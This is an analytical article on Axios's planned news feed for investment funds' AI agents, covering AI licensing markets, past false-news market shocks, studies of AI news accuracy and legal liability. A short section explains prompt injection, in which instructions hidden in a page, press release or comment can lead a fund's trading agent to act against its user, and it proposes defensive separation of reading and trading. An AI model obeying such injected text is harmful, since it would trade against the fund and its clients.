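Brian Morrissey of The Rebooting has suggested that AI companies buy so little content because most of it isn't unique. In Pachal's retelling, even the world's best enchilada recipe is worth little to an AI system that needs only one. News of a company's quarterly earnings isn't unique either, because dozens of outlets publish the same numbers, but a scoop about secret merger talks is, at least for a few minutes.

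Trading firms have paid for head starts much shorter than a few minutes. Thomson Reuters used to sell the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index at different speeds. Its fastest customers got the number at 9:54:58 a.m., other clients got it two seconds later, and the public got it at 10:00. Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second advantage in 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general. But the index came out on a schedule, so firms knew exactly when to be ready, and they knew roughly how the number would affect prices. Axios can't promise a customer a certain number of scoops, let alone scoops about companies the customer can trade.

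Clear rights may be easier to sell. Investment firms have to worry about where their information comes from. In 2021 App Annie, which sold estimates of mobile app performance, and its founder agreed to pay more than $10 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled trading firms about how the company produced the data. A fund's lawyers may therefore prefer a licence from Axios to a copy of its news from a vendor that can't explain its right to sell it.

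A supplier can also be held responsible for mistakes, though probably not for a fund's trading losses, since contracts for news and data commonly exclude that liability. If Axios gets the price of Pike Lane wrong, the fund can expect a correction and someone to complain to, which is more than it would get from most scrapers.

### Bloomberg, Dow Jones and LSEG

Financial news shows that firms will pay a great deal for news in the right form, even when free news is widely available. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) distributes Reuters news to banks and funds. Under a 30-year agreement that began in 2018, Reuters gets at least $325 million a year for that news, more than three times the revenue that Axios projected for 2022. The agreement covers a global news service with more than 2,000 journalists, so it is a poor guide to the price of one feed from Axios.

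LSEG sells Reuters stories in a form that trading software can read, tagged by company and subject. It has also connected some of its data to AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, through the Model Context Protocol. Customers need an LSEG licence to use that data.

A Bloomberg terminal costs roughly $30,000 a year per user, and a firm that wants to send Bloomberg's data to its own software generally needs a separate licence.

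Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sells a fast feed called Dow Jones Newswires and a research database called Factiva. By November 2024 it had agreed on terms for AI use with nearly 4,000 Factiva publishers, which earn royalties when customers use their work. A bank can therefore license thousands of sources for AI use through one supplier, while a contract with Axios Direct would cover only one source.

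Bloomberg, Dow Jones and LSEG negotiate the prices of their feeds for software privately, so outsiders can't tell whether Axios is cheaper.

Dow Jones's parent, News Corp, has kept its most specialised products out of its agreement with OpenAI. The 2024 announcement of the deal listed newspapers and websites, including the *Journal* and MarketWatch, but not Newswires or Factiva. Axios seems to be doing something similar by licensing its free coverage to OpenAI and holding back Pro Deals. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, told investors in February that the company was building "a moat with saltwater crocodiles", according to Digiday's *Turning scraped content into paid assets*. Axios's content is less protected, since it gives most of its journalism away.

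### What could Axios add?

A large hedge fund probably has at least one of these services already, so Axios has to offer something extra. Its best chance is stories that its own reporters get first, since it can't compete on breadth of coverage.

Some of those would be about deals at private companies, which make no stock exchange announcements. But Axios's rivals cover those deals too, and Mergermarket specialises in early reports of mergers for bankers and funds.

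Politics may be a better opportunity. Axios has strong sources in Washington, and an exclusive about a tariff or a strike on Iran could move the price of oil or a whole industry's shares. A fund that ignores news of small venture investments might want such exclusives very much. But Axios hasn't said whether the first feed will include political reporting.

Axios could also appeal to smaller funds that find the larger services too expensive, if its own price is low enough. Its tracker of more than 60,000 deals might help, because a fund could use it to look up how similar companies were priced.

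A fund that already has a terminal could test the feed before paying. For three months, it could record when each Axios exclusive arrived, when the same news appeared on the terminal and how much prices moved in between. If two stories arrived early and moved prices, the fund could roughly estimate what they were worth. The test would work best during a free trial, if Axios offers one.

### Other ways to sell to AI companies

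Most other publishers are trying to sell to companies that answer the public's questions, not to funds. The oldest method is a direct licence with an AI company. Based on a list kept by Rob Kelly, The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) says that training is becoming less common in these agreements. That fits Axios Direct, which depends on customers who need today's news.

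News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But AI companies sometimes pay partly to end a legal dispute. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. A small publisher that can't afford to sue has less to bargain with.

Publishers with deals also used to get more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). So a publisher now has to judge a deal mostly by the fee.

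Axios' *AI is the biggest threat to media — and the biggest buyer* reported in June that Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., expects the company's agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to renew. Renewals would be better evidence than the first round of deals, because by then the buyers will know how much the content helped them.

#### Marketplaces

Microsoft runs a marketplace where AI companies can license work from many publishers. The marketplace started with Microsoft's own Copilot as the buyer and seven media companies as sellers, including the AP and USA Today Co. By February it had added Yahoo as a buyer, which uses the content in its AI search engine, Scout. A source told Digiday that publishers get a share of what Yahoo pays, based on a rate per thousand uses. Amazon was working on its own marketplace at the time but had announced few details.

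Microsoft's Nikhil Kolar said access to premium content produced a "marked improvement" in how well the company's AI served users. He gave no figures, and Microsoft earns more if buyers believe him. Still, answer quality is the right thing to measure, because scraping will remain cheaper than buying news.

Google is testing a different system, in which it pays publishers when it judges that their work contributed significantly to an answer from Gemini or AI search, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. Publishers see a monthly total, but Google doesn't explain how it calculated it. They can leave the program, but they have little power to negotiate higher payments. Vogel complained that he can't block Google's AI crawler because Google uses the same one for search.

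#### The Internet Licensing Collective

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) lets an AI company license content from many publishers at once. The nonprofit launched in November with more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo is its first customer and will use the content in Scout.

Yahoo pays a single fee for the whole collection. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the ILC, wouldn't disclose the amount, but he told Guaglione (2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*) that the percentage of revenue a customer pays rises as its revenue grows. A new company can therefore start cheaply.

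The collective then divides the money according to how the customer used each publisher's work. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab post, quotes rules under which payment depends on how much content an answer uses and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher might earn less when its article is used only to check a fact. That could be bad for a publisher like Axios, whose stories may contain one valuable fact and not much else. A hedge fund might pay a lot for the same fact if it received it early.

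Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could earn publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. No AI company has offered to pay that much.

Yahoo is also an unusual first customer. It publishes news itself, and it was among the first supporters of the licensing standard that the collective grew out of, according to RSL Standard's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025). Yahoo was also the first outside buyer in Microsoft's marketplace, and two new markets with the same first customer are weak evidence of broad demand.

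#### Charges per crawl

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in 2025 and introduced a service that lets publishers set a price for each visit and blocks crawlers that don't pay it. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block* reported that the service was still being tested and that one executive doubted it would work across the whole internet. The service also does little about crawlers that pass as human visitors.

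The amounts per page are small. If Axios could charge as much as the most expensive scrapers, 2.2 cents a page, it would need about 227 million paid crawls to earn $5 million. By comparison, its website had about 32.9 million visits in March.

#### Preparing content before there is a buyer

USA Today Co. is changing its web pages, hoping more AI companies will license its content. Kara Chiles, who runs product management, told Guaglione that the company is testing several formats and recording which bots visit and what they look for. It also tracks what Google cites in its AI answers. Most of the work is on page structure and labels that human readers won't notice.

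The visitor records could be the most useful part. If a bank's bots kept returning to stories about one industry, USA Today Co. would have a reason to call the bank. But companies can hide which bots are theirs, and USA Today Co. hasn't reported any income from the changes.

| Route | Buyer | Permitted use | Who sets the price | Disclosed income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct licence | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others | Training, retrieval or both, depending on the contract | Publisher and AI company negotiate | Mostly secret; News Corp reportedly gets over $250 million in five years |
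| Microsoft marketplace | Microsoft and Yahoo | Retrieval for AI answers | Buyer pays per thousand uses; who sets the rate is unclear | None |
| Amazon marketplace (planned in February) | AI developers | Not announced | Not announced | None |
| Google's pilot | Google | Contributions to AI answers | Google | None; each publisher sees its own total |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Yahoo | AI answers in Scout | Collective and customer agree a fee linked to revenue | None |
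| Charge per crawl | Any crawler that agrees to pay | Copying a page, under the publisher's terms | Publisher | None |
| Axios Direct, first feed | Investment companies | Not announced | Axios, by company size and assets | None |

Axios could use several of these routes at once, as long as it doesn't promise anyone exclusive rights. But it would risk selling the same story cheaply in one place and expensively in another. If Axios put Pro Deals stories into a marketplace, a fund might get them through a chatbot for $20 a month.

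### How many funds would Axios need?

The fees, costs and customer numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that of every ten customers, seven are small funds paying $50,000 a year, two are medium-sized funds paying $150,000, and one is a large fund paying $500,000. The average fee is $115,000 a year. Suppose also that the feed costs $2 million a year to run, mostly for engineers, editors and sales staff, plus $5,000 to support each customer.

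| Average annual fee | Customers needed to cover costs | Customers needed for $5 million in revenue | Customers needed for $10 million in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 (small funds only) | 45 | 100 | 200 |
| $115,000 (the mix above) | 19 | 44 | 87 |
| $250,000 (more large funds) | 9 | 20 | 40 |

With the mixed group, Axios would need 19 customers to cover its costs. With 44 customers, the feed would bring in about $5 million, or 5 percent of the total for a company with $100 million in revenue. The profit would be about $2.8 million, which might matter more to Axios than the revenue.

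Finding 44 customers could be difficult. Axios Pro had more than 3,000 subscribers in 2022. If each firm had five subscribers, that would be about 600 firms. If a quarter of those firms traded listed shares often enough to want fast news, Axios would have 150 good prospects and need to sell to almost a third of them. It could also approach firms that don't subscribe to Axios Pro, but it would lose the advantage of an existing relationship.

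Some of the income from the feed might also replace subscription income. If an agent summarises every story for a fund's staff, the fund may not need as many Pro Deals subscriptions. A small fund that bought the feed for $50,000 and cancelled ten subscriptions at $2,500 each would add only $25,000 to Axios's revenue. If every customer cancelled ten subscriptions, Axios would need 56 customers instead of 44 to add $5 million.

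Axios would also have to keep its customers. If one in five left each year, it would need about nine new ones a year to stay at 44. The large funds would be the hardest to replace. Four or five of them would supply more than two-fifths of the feed's revenue, and it would take 20 small funds to make up for losing two large ones.

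## What can go wrong when software acts on a news feed?

A fund's agent can lose money if a story is wrong or old, or if the agent misreads it. Text inside a story can also trick an agent into doing something the fund never asked for. A good feed reduces some of these risks, but a fund that trades within seconds will usually have traded before any correction arrives.

The invented merger of Northmoor Foods and Pike Lane Kitchens could go wrong at every step:

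| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios publishes the story | The story is wrong or out of date | The price is $430 million instead of $340 million |
| The agent reads it | The agent misreads it | It treats "in talks" as a signed deal |
| The agent decides what to do | It takes text in a source for an instruction | It follows wording in a quoted document |
| The fund trades | Other agents react at the same moment | The shares have already jumped when the order arrives |
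| Axios corrects the story | The correction comes late or goes missing | The connection fails just before the new version |

Suppose Pike Lane's shares trade on a stock exchange and the company is worth $300 million before the story. A reporter swaps two digits, so the agent reads $430 million instead of $340 million. It buys $2 million of shares while the price is climbing, at an average price that values Pike Lane at $400 million. Axios then corrects the figure, the shares settle at a value of $340 million, and the fund has lost $300,000.

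A human trader could make the same mistake, but would take longer and might call someone first.

### United Airlines, September 2008

On 8 September 2008, shares in UAL, the parent of United Airlines, lost about three-quarters of their value in 14 minutes because of a bankruptcy story from 2002.

The *Chicago Tribune* had published the story when UAL actually filed for bankruptcy, and a copy was still on the website of its sister paper, the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. Late on Saturday, 6 September, a link to it appeared in the site's list of popular business stories. According to *Update on United Airlines story*, a Google News blog post by Cohen (2008), Google's crawler found no link at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time, found one at 10:36 and copied the article 19 seconds later. The article had no date of its own, but the page had "September 7, 2008" at the top because it was already Sunday in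 Florida, so Google News indexed the article as new.

The story then did no visible harm for about 33 hours. On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a small research firm, searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the story, the firm's president told the Honolulu Advertiser. The firm sent a headline to subscribers on Bloomberg terminals at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). UAL's shares had barely moved that morning before the headline went out.

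Bloomberg's reporters noticed the fall at 10:59 and published UAL's denial at 11:06. Nasdaq halted trading about a minute later. Seconds after that, Bloomberg News published its own wrong headline, citing the *Tribune* as saying UAL had filed for bankruptcy.

United Airlines' shares had closed at $12.30 on Friday and fell as low as $3. They recovered most of the loss that day but still closed 11.2 percent down. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) found that the effect lasted for days. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*. A fund that sold 100,000 shares at $3 got $300,000 for shares that were worth about $1.09 million by the close.

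Tribune Co., which owned both newspapers, said the text and the readers' comments below it made clear that the story was from 2002. A careful reader would probably have noticed. But the traders on Bloomberg had a new headline from a paid service, and checking it would have taken time while the price was falling.

### The Associated Press, April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Some AP staff had received a convincing phishing email less than an hour earlier, according to WTKR's *AP Twitter account hacked Dow plunges as a result* (2013).

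The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 145 points, or about 1 percent, between 1:08 and 1:10. Oil prices and government bond yields also fell. The Associated Press said at 1:12 that the tweet was false (Associated Press, 2013). Prices quickly returned to about their previous levels.

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, cited a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. Anyone who did nothing lost money only on paper, but people who sold in those few minutes and had to buy back at a higher price took real losses. Many people suspected trading programs because the fall was so fast, but it's impossible to tell from the timing alone which trades were made by programs and which by people.

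### Would a better feed have helped?

In 2008, a reliable publication date would have stopped Google News from treating the article as new. Vetting would have helped at the next step, when someone at a research firm passed the story along without checking it. The bad headline reached traders through an expensive professional service, so paying for news didn't protect them. Dow Jones quickly used the incident to promote its own news in a full-page advertisement. A Dow Jones spokeswoman told Columbia Journalism Review that the company's journalists edited any outside material carried on its wire. Axios could make a similar promise if its feed contains only its own reporting.

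Version numbers would have helped less. They would have let software link the 11:06 denial to the 10:53 headline and withdraw any memo based on that headline, but a fund that sold at 10:55 would still have lost the money.

A date wouldn't have helped in 2013, because the tweet was new. The source mattered more, because the hackers had taken over the AP's Twitter account but not its wire service. Reason's *Hacked AP Twitter Feed Causes Brief Stock Market Slump* (2013) reported that the AP told its wire subscribers the tweet was false. A program that read only the wire would not have traded on the tweet, though it might have sold if it also reacted to falling prices. If hackers got into the system that publishes a feed, they could send a false story with a correct date, a version number and the publisher's name.

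Editors at good news organisations also make mistakes under pressure. In April 2025 a White House adviser, asked about a pause in new tariffs, said only that the president would decide. An account on X with about 1,100 followers turned this into a headline that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Reuters and CNBC repeated it, and share prices rose sharply, according to WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. A paid feed from either company might well have included the error.

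### How accurately does AI relay the news?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest studies of the subject, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own stories where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

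They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a link that didn't support the claim, were the most common, at 31 percent. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent of answers, and 14 percent left out important context. Gemini had problems in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18 and 22 percent.

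Several of the errors would worry a trader. Asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and also gave the date of his death. Other assistants combined articles from different days, which may be why 47 percent of the answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems, even without counting problems with sourcing. The price of a merger can also change from one report to the next as talks continue. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant errors in the quotations, some of which were apparently invented.

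The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds.

Tests in 2026 are more encouraging. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about BBC stories over two weeks in February, usually within a day of publication. The chatbots got 88.1 percent right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent. The questions were multiple choice, so they were easier than what a fund would ask. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the choices, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

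The British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and didn't always give the same answer to the same question. In August, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) described a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse.

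These studies used different questions and standards, so the fall from 45 percent in 2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026 doesn't measure progress. The EBU's journalists counted a bad link as a problem even when the answer was right, while the February test counted only wrong answers.

### Which errors would remain in a feed?

A chatbot has to find the right story before it can read it, and most of the errors in the February test came from that search. A feed delivers the story, so an agent that relies on it could avoid most of them. The researchers sorted all 1,497 errors by type:

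| Type of error | Share of errors | Would a structured feed help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found nothing useful | 38.8 percent | Yes, if the story is in the feed |
| Used another source with different details | 32.7 percent | Yes, if the agent uses only the feed |
| Gave the answer in an unusable form | 9.2 percent | No, but software can detect it |
| Trusted its own reasoning over the source | 8.2 percent | Not much |
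| Attached a fact to the wrong person, company or place | 4.5 percent | Partly, with identification numbers |
| Misread the right source | 3.3 percent | Partly, with separate fields for key facts |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8 percent | Partly, with dates and versions |
| Dropped a word such as "proposed" | 1.5 percent | Partly, with a status field |

Without the first two types, 426 errors would remain in 12,600 answers, or 3.4 percent. At that rate, an agent that answered 100 questions a day would make three or four mistakes daily. This is a rough guess, because newer models may do better and a fund's questions may be harder. None of these studies tested Axios Direct or any agent that trades.

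The last row has only 23 errors, but one of them could cost a fund a lot of money. Confusing "proposed" with "enacted" is much like confusing "in talks" with "agreed", and a single trade based on such a mistake could lose more than a hundred wrong answers about who attended a meeting.

A feed also can't prevent errors that start with a false claim in the analyst's question. When the same researchers added small false claims to their questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, depending on the model. The weakest model accepted the false claim 64 percent of the time. If an analyst asks why Northmoor agreed to pay $430 million, the agent may explain the supposed deal when it should answer that there is no agreement and that the price is wrong.

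### When a source contains instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for a request from its user. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. Someone who wants to mislead a fund's agent might hide instructions in a web page, a press release or a comment under an article.

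An edited feed is a safer source than the open web because outsiders can't publish in it directly. But reporters quote outsiders, and an agent may follow a link from the feed to a company's website. The fund will probably also give the agent emails and research from elsewhere, so cleaning up one source wouldn't make the others safe.

Model developers train their models to resist these attacks, but a fund would be unwise to rely on that alone. It can also use one program to read the news and a separate one to trade. The trading program would accept only a few fixed fields, such as the company and the size of the order, and would enforce limits that no text could change. An attacker could still trick the reading program into suggesting a bad trade, but the limits would prevent a sale of the whole portfolio.

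### Who gets the news first?

In July 2013, Thomson Reuters suspended its practice of giving its fastest customers the University of Michigan's consumer survey two seconds before other paying clients, while New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated. The company had bought the distribution rights from the university and maintained that a private company could lawfully sell such data to subscribers first. Paying clients still got the survey five minutes before the public.

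Schneiderman thought the early sale was unfair to other investors. New York's Martin Act gave him a strong position because it lets the attorney general pursue securities fraud without proving intent to deceive. In 2014 Business Wire, which distributes companies' press releases, also agreed to stop selling its feed directly to high-speed traders. A firm with a direct connection could react slightly sooner than one that got the same release through another service.

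No general US law requires a news company to give everyone a story at the same time. Insider trading law mostly punishes deception, such as a breach of trust by someone with confidential information. In the 1980s R. Foster Winans, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, told a stockbroker the contents of his column before publication, and they shared in the profits from trading on it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1987, splitting evenly on securities fraud but agreeing unanimously on mail and wire fraud. Winans had no right to sell the column's contents because they belonged to the *Journal*, whereas Axios would be selling its own reporting.

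Other rules still limit what a fund can do with an early story:

- Listed companies generally can't give important news to favoured investors before the public. This rule, Regulation FD, applies to companies and people acting for them, not to journalists who find the news out.
- A fund can break the law by trading on a tip if it knows, or should know, that an insider leaked the information in breach of a duty and for personal benefit. A leak to a reporter doesn't always meet that test, but a fund can't easily judge the motives of unnamed sources.
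- The rule for tender offers, in which a buyer asks shareholders directly for their shares, is stricter. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards an offer, a fund generally can't trade on non-public information that it has reason to know came from either company or its insiders. Nobody has to have breached a duty.

The tender offer rule could matter a lot for merger scoops. If Axios sent the Northmoor story to 44 funds ten minutes before publishing it, the news might not yet count as public. Citing "two people familiar with the talks" could also give the funds reason to think the news came from an insider. The risk would shrink if Axios published the story everywhere at once.

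Axios doesn't appear to have disclosed whether customers of the feed will see stories before Pro Deals subscribers or visitors to its free site. Peterson compared the first feed to Bloomberg's "lightning-fast access", but fast delivery doesn't necessarily mean early publication. An agent can act on a story in seconds, while a subscriber may not open an email for half an hour, so the feed would give its customers an advantage even if Axios sent stories to everyone at the same moment. Deliberately delaying stories for everyone else would be harder to defend, especially to Pro Deals subscribers, who already pay for scoops as they break.

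### Who pays for a mistake?

The fund would probably bear most of its own trading losses. American courts have long been reluctant to make news companies pay investors for honest mistakes. In the early 1920s, New York courts rejected a claim from an investor who traded on a Dow Jones ticker report that misreported a Supreme Court ruling. In 1987, a New York City court dismissed a similar claim from a subscriber to Dow Jones's electronic news service. He said he lost money because a report about a Canadian company didn't make clear that the prices were in Canadian dollars.

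Contracts for news usually exclude such losses too. The company a story is about may have a different claim from a trader who relied on the story. After the 2008 mistake, United asked the *Sun-Sentinel* for a retraction and explored its legal options, though the ABA Journal's *Will Misdated Report About United Airlines Bring Legal Consequences?* said it was unclear whether the mistake would have legal consequences.

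In 2008, Google and Tribune blamed each other, and Columbia Journalism Review argued that Bloomberg shared responsibility because it decided who could post on its terminals. If an agent were involved, the model's developer and the fund's engineers could also be blamed. To find out which step had failed, the fund would need to keep the version of the story that the agent read, the agent's answer and the time of the order.

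An investment adviser owes its clients a legal duty of care, and buying an agent doesn't transfer that duty to its developer, so the fund can't simply blame the software. Axios could also lose trust over an error it didn't make. The EBU report cites BBC research in which 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

A fund can protect itself by waiting for a second source, limiting the size of automatic trades or asking a person to approve large ones. Waiting five minutes would have been enough in 2013, and 13 minutes in 2008. But a hedge fund that waits that long loses most of the speed it would be paying for.
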